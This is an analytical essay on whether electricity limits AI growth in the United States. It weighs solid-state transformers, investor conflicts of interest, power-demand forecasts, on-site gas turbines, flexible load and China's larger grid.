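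Whether the device saves energy depends on what it replaces. NC State, working with the New York Power Authority and the research institute EPRI, tested a 1 MW prototype on a live distribution line. It lost about 2% of the power, compared with about 4% for an ordinary transformer combined with a rectifier, which converts alternating to direct current. With that difference, a 1 GW campus would save about 20 MW, the output of 20 Kaleidos reactors. A house that runs on alternating current has no rectifier to replace, so it would not get the same saving.

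Heron Power's first product, the Heron Link, is a 5 MW unit that combines a solid-state transformer with an inverter, which converts direct current to alternating current. Drew Baglino, a former Tesla executive, founded the company. In February 2026 Price-Wright and McEntush wrote that Heron was preparing to break ground on a 40 GW factory. Touriño Jacobo (2026) reports in *Startup Heron Power to build 40GW power conversion manufacturing facility in California* that in August the company chose a former warehouse in Morgan Hill, California, where it will invest more than $100 million and plans to begin commercial production in late 2027. The 40 GW is the total capacity of the equipment the factory could make in a year, not new generation. The published figures do not quite match, since the planned 10,000 units of 5 MW would total 50 GW. Heron has also won a pilot project with the German energy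 company RWE, as Colthorpe (2026) reports in *US power conversion manufacturers in spotlight*.

If the factory succeeds, it will relieve only part of the transformer shortage. Heron's design avoids the scarce grain-oriented steel, according to Latitude Media, an energy news outlet. But the Heron Link works at medium voltage, the range used by local distribution lines. A large campus would still need conventional high-voltage transformers in its substation, and those have the worst delays. Solid-state transformers also depend on silicon carbide chips, whose manufacturers are short of capacity and concentrated in a few countries, according to INL's *Solid State Transformers* (2026). The new design could therefore move the bottleneck from one layer of the stack to another, a risk McEntush himself warns about.

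Engineers have other doubts about the new transformers. INL rates the components as mature but says that complete units cost more than conventional transformers and that power electronics tend to be less reliable, particularly under heat and voltage surges. *Toward Next-Generation AI Data Centers*, a review from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (Lee, Wojda and colleagues, 2026), concludes that long-term reliability must improve substantially before these devices can replace ordinary transformers at scale. Fast switching strains the insulation. A steel-and-copper transformer can survive a short circuit long enough for a breaker to act, but semiconductor switches must detect the fault and stop the current almost at once. EPRI adds that standards for using the devices on distribution systems are lacking or nonexistent.

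Baglino designs his transformers to last 20 years, well short of the 33 years McEntush gives for distribution transformers. A data center that replaces its servers every few years may accept that, but a utility with millions of transformers to maintain has more reason to wait. Price-Wright and McEntush do not discuss these problems in their announcement.

### His policies and his firm's investments

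In 2024 McEntush wanted simpler environmental reviews but left most of the work to entrepreneurs and free markets. A year later he asked the government for much more. He called for a "comprehensive industrial strategy" for batteries, with faster permits, targeted subsidies and long-term purchase contracts. These contracts guarantee a factory's future sales so that banks will lend the money to build it. For minerals, he also proposed insurance that pays producers when prices fall below a set level.

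He does not think the United States can do this alone. He argues that tariffs and bans often just move Chinese production to a third country, so he wants to build new supply chains with allies and partners such as South Korea, Japan, Mexico and Vietnam. His model is Tesla's partnership with Panasonic, a Japanese company whose experience helped an American battery factory reach competitive output much sooner than it could have by starting from scratch.

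Permitting reform is the easiest of these proposals to defend, since it would help long transmission lines and large plants as well as local power. Subsidies and guaranteed purchases are riskier because the buyer, possibly the taxpayer, bears the loss if a technology disappoints or a cheaper one appears. McEntush does not estimate what his program would cost.

Some of the money could also go to Heron Power, Base Power and Radiant, in which his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, has invested. McEntush co-wrote the announcement of the Heron investment. In the August 2025 essay, he calls Base Power "our portfolio company" but mentions Radiant without disclosing the firm's stake.

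These investments give him a conflict of interest, which matters most for claims that outsiders cannot yet check, such as how cheap a factory-built reactor will be or how soon solid-state transformers will lower bills. It may also affect which remedies he emphasizes. He lists sensors and better wires for existing transmission lines among the technologies the grid needs but says little about them, although utilities can install them within three years. The conflict does not make his account of the grid wrong. His figures on the interconnection queue agree with a federal laboratory's, and the engineering case for batteries near the user does not depend on who owns the batteries. The investments are also not evidence that the products will work, because venture capitalists expect many of their investments to fail and make their money on the few that succeed.

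## Does electricity limit AI? His argument beside others

McEntush shows that the United States builds power plants and power lines slowly. Whether that slows AI depends on how much power AI companies need, how soon they need it, and what else they might run short of. Other writers have estimated those needs, and they disagree about whether electricity is the main obstacle.

### AI's needs in gigawatts

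Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the boldest forecasts in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He extrapolated the growth of training runs, the long computations that produce AI models, and expected the largest cluster of chips to need about 1 GW in 2026, 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. A 100 GW cluster would use more than a fifth of American electricity production. His forecast for 2026 has held up well, since Quartz (2026) reported that five data centers of at least 1 GW were due to come online that year.

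Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) gave a lower figure of at least 50 GW for the American AI industry by 2028. Anthropic cited forecasts of world demand, such as the RAND Corporation's 117 GW for 2028, and noted that the United States accounted for almost half of the power that data centers used worldwide. It also expected a single training run at the frontier to require a 2 GW data center in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. A handful of competing companies would then need 20 to 25 GW for training, and inference (running finished models for users) would need roughly as much again or more. Since a gigawatt campus could take two years to build, developers had to have their permits by 2026, and Anthropic wrote that the country was not on track.

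The 50 GW is what Anthropic thinks the US needs to keep its lead in AI, so with less, the country would lose market share before anyone's research stopped. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Covering electricity price increases* repeated the figure but gave a less definite deadline, "over the next several years".

Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, asked the White House to aim for 100 GW of new capacity a year nationwide, enough to cover retiring plants and ordinary growth as well as AI. He warned of an "electron gap" because China had added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States 51 GW. Most of China's additions were solar and wind, so the gap in electricity generated is smaller than the gap in capacity. Lehane's remedies are close to McEntush's: tax credits for transformer factories, loans to compete with subsidized Chinese manufacturers, faster permits, and Texas's method of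 connecting first and managing congestion later. But Lehane says outright that limits on electricity threaten America's lead in AI. Both AI companies would gain from cheaper and faster power, so their forecasts warrant the same caution as McEntush's praise for companies his firm has invested in.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank with no data centers of its own, makes a stronger claim than McEntush ever has. Its paper *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”* calls power "the significant binding constraint on AI progress", meaning that more power would speed up AI much more than more of anything else would.

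Comparing growth rates can make the strain on the grid look worse than it is. *A 'mismatch in timing'* (Arshad, 2026) reports an insurance broker's finding that data centers' demand is growing 19% a year and the grid 2%. But data centers used only 4.4% of the country's electricity in 2023. Growth of 19% on that base adds about 0.8% to national demand, which a grid growing by 2% can absorb if the new capacity is in the right place. If both rates continued for five years, data centers' share would more than double, and the grid would have much less room to absorb their growth.

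### The price of power and the price of waiting

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, has become less worried about power. Its 2024 analysis, *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, found that power was likely to become a constraint before chip manufacturing capacity did. By December 2025, four of its researchers were arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think, according to *AI energy use*, a page that collects Epoch AI's research. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that American AI data centers could demand 100 GW by 2030 if the trend continues. He thinks supply will probably keep up, because energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

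The arithmetic supports him. A 1 GW campus running at full load for a year would pay:

8,760,000 MWh × $50 = $438 million

8,760,000 MWh × $100 = $876 million

The campus itself costs tens of billions of dollars. Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?* gives an older estimate of $30 billion per gigawatt, about two-thirds of it for chips. OpenAI's Stargate program, which Lehane describes as a commitment of $500 billion for 10 GW, implies $50 billion. Spread evenly over five years, without interest, that is $10 billion a year. Electricity at $50 per MWh adds about 4% to this and at $100 about 9%. (With Asterisk's lower cost, the shares are 7% and 15%.)

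Delay costs far more than electricity. If a finished $50 billion campus sat idle for a year, its owner would lose $10 billion worth of the equipment's useful life, as much as 23 years of power would cost at $50 per MWh. An owner who expected a delay would postpone buying the chips, but would still lose a year of revenue and perhaps fall behind competitors. Either way, the owner should be willing to pay double for electricity that comes a year sooner.

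Higher prices do bring in new generation. In Texas, Works in Progress reports, maximum solar output rose from 4 GW in December 2020 to 29.8 GW in September 2025. As midday solar supply grew, the price at 1 p.m. fell from 93% of the day's highest hourly price to 39%, which gave developers a reason to build sources that supply power at other hours. The magazine concludes that the country has the electricity, and that the problem is connecting data centers to it. Ostrovsky also says that grid connections have held AI companies back. This is close to McEntush's complaint about delivery. Even an AI company that can outbid other buyers for electricity can't pay a utility to finish a three-year substation project next month.

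### Gas turbines on the site

So companies make their own power. Ostrovsky's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which used gas turbines to bring a 140 MW data center online in 122 days. A turbine burns gas from a pipeline to spin a generator, and developers can install small ones much faster than a utility can build a transmission line.

A site that relies only on its own generators has to provide its own backup. If a 1 GW campus uses 50 MW turbines, it needs 20 running at all times and perhaps four more, or 20% extra capacity, to cover repairs and breakdowns. It also needs batteries or other equipment to smooth the jumps in load when thousands of chips start or stop together.

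*The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter's summary of findings by the International Energy Agency, says that developers have proposed 70 GW of on-site power capacity but are building only 5.6 GW, almost all of it in the United States. The agency warns of poor reliability and fuel bottlenecks. Larger permanent gas plants also take longer to build. Anthropic expected at least two years of construction after permitting, which would erase much of the advantage over waiting for the grid.

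Turbines can also harm people who live nearby. xAI's turbines in Memphis reportedly lacked pollution controls, and Ostrovsky cites an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers that found that nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines were installed. A company can avoid this by fitting the controls and getting an air permit first, but then it will need more than 122 days.

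A single site can also need more power than any one plant can supply. The largest American power plant has a capacity of about 7 GW, Ostrovsky notes, while a frontier training run could need 10 GW by 2030. In October 2025, Epoch AI described how a company could split a 10 GW run among a dozen sites over thousands of kilometers. Epoch AI expected developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first, which suggests that developers still find it easier to bring more power to one site than to coordinate chips across distant ones.

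### Flexible load

Another way around the shortage is to use the grid when it has spare capacity. Coal plants and the more efficient kind of gas plant have run at only 50–55% of capacity over the past decade, according to S&P Global's *Navigating US data center energy demand*. The grid runs short in a few peak hours, on summer afternoons and winter mornings. A flexible load, meaning a user that can cut its power draw for short periods, could avoid those hours.

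*Rethinking Load Growth*, a Duke University study (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), estimated how much this would free up. If a region's operators are prepared to serve 100 GW but its load exceeds 90 GW in only a few dozen hours a year, new data centers could draw 10 GW the rest of the time. During those few dozen hours, they would cut back enough to keep the total at 100 GW. The researchers did this kind of calculation for 22 grid areas that serve 95% of American load. The areas could take 76 GW of new load if its potential energy use over the year were cut by 0.25%, and 126 GW if it were cut by 1%, as Facilities Dive reported. On paper, even the lower figure exceeds the 50 GW that Anthropic wants.

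Giving up 0.25% of a year's electricity is equivalent to shutting down completely for 22 hours, but most cuts would be partial and spread over more hours. In Latitude Media's *The US grid may have over 100 GW of load to spare*, Norris says a data center would keep at least half of its load during 73 of those hours. The average cut would last about two hours, which batteries could cover. If the campus let its chips idle instead, it would waste $25 million, or 0.25% of its $10 billion annual capital cost. That loss would be well worth taking if it let the campus connect even a week sooner.

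Ostrovsky could reply that data centers would already be doing this if it were easy. Operators can send some inference to another region, as eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* explains, but a large training run links thousands of chips and has to save its progress before it stops. Someone also has to build and pay for the batteries. The Duke total compares load with what each region's operators can serve, so it doesn't show whether the substation nearest a developer's site has a spare transformer. Lehane says that OpenAI designs its data centers to draw less power at peak times. If grid operators reward that with faster connections, flexibility could relieve the shortage of generation at peak hours, but companies would still need the transformers and wires that McEntush describes.

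### Delays and growth since 2025

Lack of power has left some equipment idle. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said on a podcast in late 2025 that he had chips in inventory that he could not plug in because he lacked finished buildings close to power. In November 2025, Bloomberg reported that two new data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty because the city's utility could not yet supply them. Lehane wrote that supply chain bottlenecks, from minerals to grid equipment, had already delayed projects.

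The broadest count comes from Currence, an energy data company. *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reports that Currence expected delays to 30–50% of the large data-center capacity due to open in 2026. Developers had scheduled about 16 GW, but only 5 GW was visibly under construction in July. Construction normally takes 12 to 18 months, so if the other 11 GW had not started, the delayed share would be closer to 70%. Currence blames power, construction problems and unreliable schedules, and local opposition also slows projects, so its count is an upper limit on the delays due to electricity. Fewer than 10% of the announced facilities plan to generate some or all of their power on site, but they account for nearly half of the announced capacity, which suggests that the biggest developers don't expect the grid to be ready.

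Meanwhile, AI's total capacity kept growing quickly. Epoch AI put it at about 30 GW worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand. Epoch AI calculates this by multiplying the number of AI chips sold by their rated power, and by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other equipment. The method counts a chip in Nadella's inventory as if it were running, so it cannot reveal a power shortage. Construction sites provide better evidence of one. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest site would grow from 1 GW in late 2026 to 2.3 GW a year later and 5.3 GW by late 2028, close to what Anthropic said it would need.

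A rough calculation suggests how much a lack of power could delay growth. Suppose that world capacity was due to double from 30 to 60 GW in a year, and that 8 GW, half of Currence's 16, slipped entirely for lack of power. Capacity would reach 52 GW, and if it then kept growing at a rate that doubles it each year, it would reach 60 about two and a half months late. With 11 GW missing, the delay would be about three and a half months. A few months matter a great deal to companies racing each other, but they are much shorter than the yearslong waits in McEntush's essays, partly because companies can choose among many sites and sources of power. The shortfall could build up, though, if each year's projects slipped further than the last.

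Individual programs have started more slowly. Stargate, announced in January 2025, had only 0.3 GW in operation by April 2026. Epoch AI projected that month that it would exceed 9 GW by 2029.

### Chips, data and machines

In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. This doesn't contradict Nadella, since some companies can lack chips while others lack powered buildings to put them in. Epoch also estimated that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, so power had not kept one of the leading companies from greatly expanding its computing budget.

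McEntush also worries about chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI processors, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures them. He calls for an "American TSMC" and writes that the whole electro-industrial stack "remains strategically exposed" until the United States has its own leading chip factories and its own plants for packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into a working unit. If a war or blockade cut off Taiwan, spare electricity in Texas would be of little use. The two problems call for different remedies, because the loss of Taiwan's chips would be sudden, while a slow grid causes delays every year.

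In a16z's collection of predictions for 2026, his colleague Will Bitsky wrote that computing constraints and data-center construction had defined 2025, and that data constraints would define 2026. He meant unrecorded industrial knowledge, such as how a technician repairs a machine. AI companies pay heavily to collect this knowledge and may well need it to automate factories. But computing was still constrained at the end of 2026, with chips scarce and data centers behind schedule.

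*The Electric Slide* (McCormick and D'Amico, 2025), the essay closest to McEntush's work on manufacturing, treats AI as the smaller prize. It came out the day after his essay on the stack and cites it with approval. Packy McCormick writes the business newsletter Not Boring, and Sam D'Amico founded Impulse Labs. Their "electric stack" has four layers: batteries, magnets and motors, power electronics, and the small processors inside machines. They calculate that its cost has fallen 99% since 1990, or 12.6% a year, and say that China makes 75% of the world's lithium-ion batteries and 90% of its neodymium magnets.

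McCormick and D'Amico argue that intelligence is worth more when energy and machines are abundant, so the country that controls both gains when AI becomes cheap. On this view, China releases its AI models openly to drive down the price of something its rival sells. That is a guess about motives, and they mention the simpler explanation that a country without the best chips can still win users by giving its models away. Their main point doesn't depend on that guess. If they are right, the United States could solve AI's power problem and still lose the industries in which AI would do physical work. McEntush also fears losing those industries, but he counts advanced AI as part of what the stack makes possible, while McCormick and D'Amico think America overrates it.

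### China's larger grid

China is a test of whether electricity limits AI, because it has plenty of power and too few advanced chips. McEntush says its grid is twice as large as America's, and McCormick and D'Amico say the country generates 2.5 times as much electricity. After touring China's AI hubs in 2025, Rui Ma, the founder of the media company Tech Buzz China, wrote that people there considered energy a "solved problem", according to Fortune (2025).

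China's larger grid has not given it the lead in computing. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, which explains the assumptions behind a scenario of AI's future, puts China's share of the world's AI computing power at about 15%. More electricity at home does not get Chinese companies Nvidia's chips. They have rented computing from data centers abroad to use them, and in November 2026 Washington restricted that as well.

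The comparison shows that abundant electricity alone is not enough for AI. It doesn't show that the United States has enough electricity, because American companies have better access to chips but a slower grid.

McEntush remarks in passing that Chinese clusters keep growing on older chips because the grid can power them. Epoch AI estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, chips three years behind would use about 2.7 times as much electricity for the same work (1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4), so a Chinese campus would need about 2.7 GW to match an American one of 1 GW. China can spare that, since it adds over 400 GW of generating capacity in a year. But older chips are also slower, so the campus would need many more of them, and China has trouble making enough.
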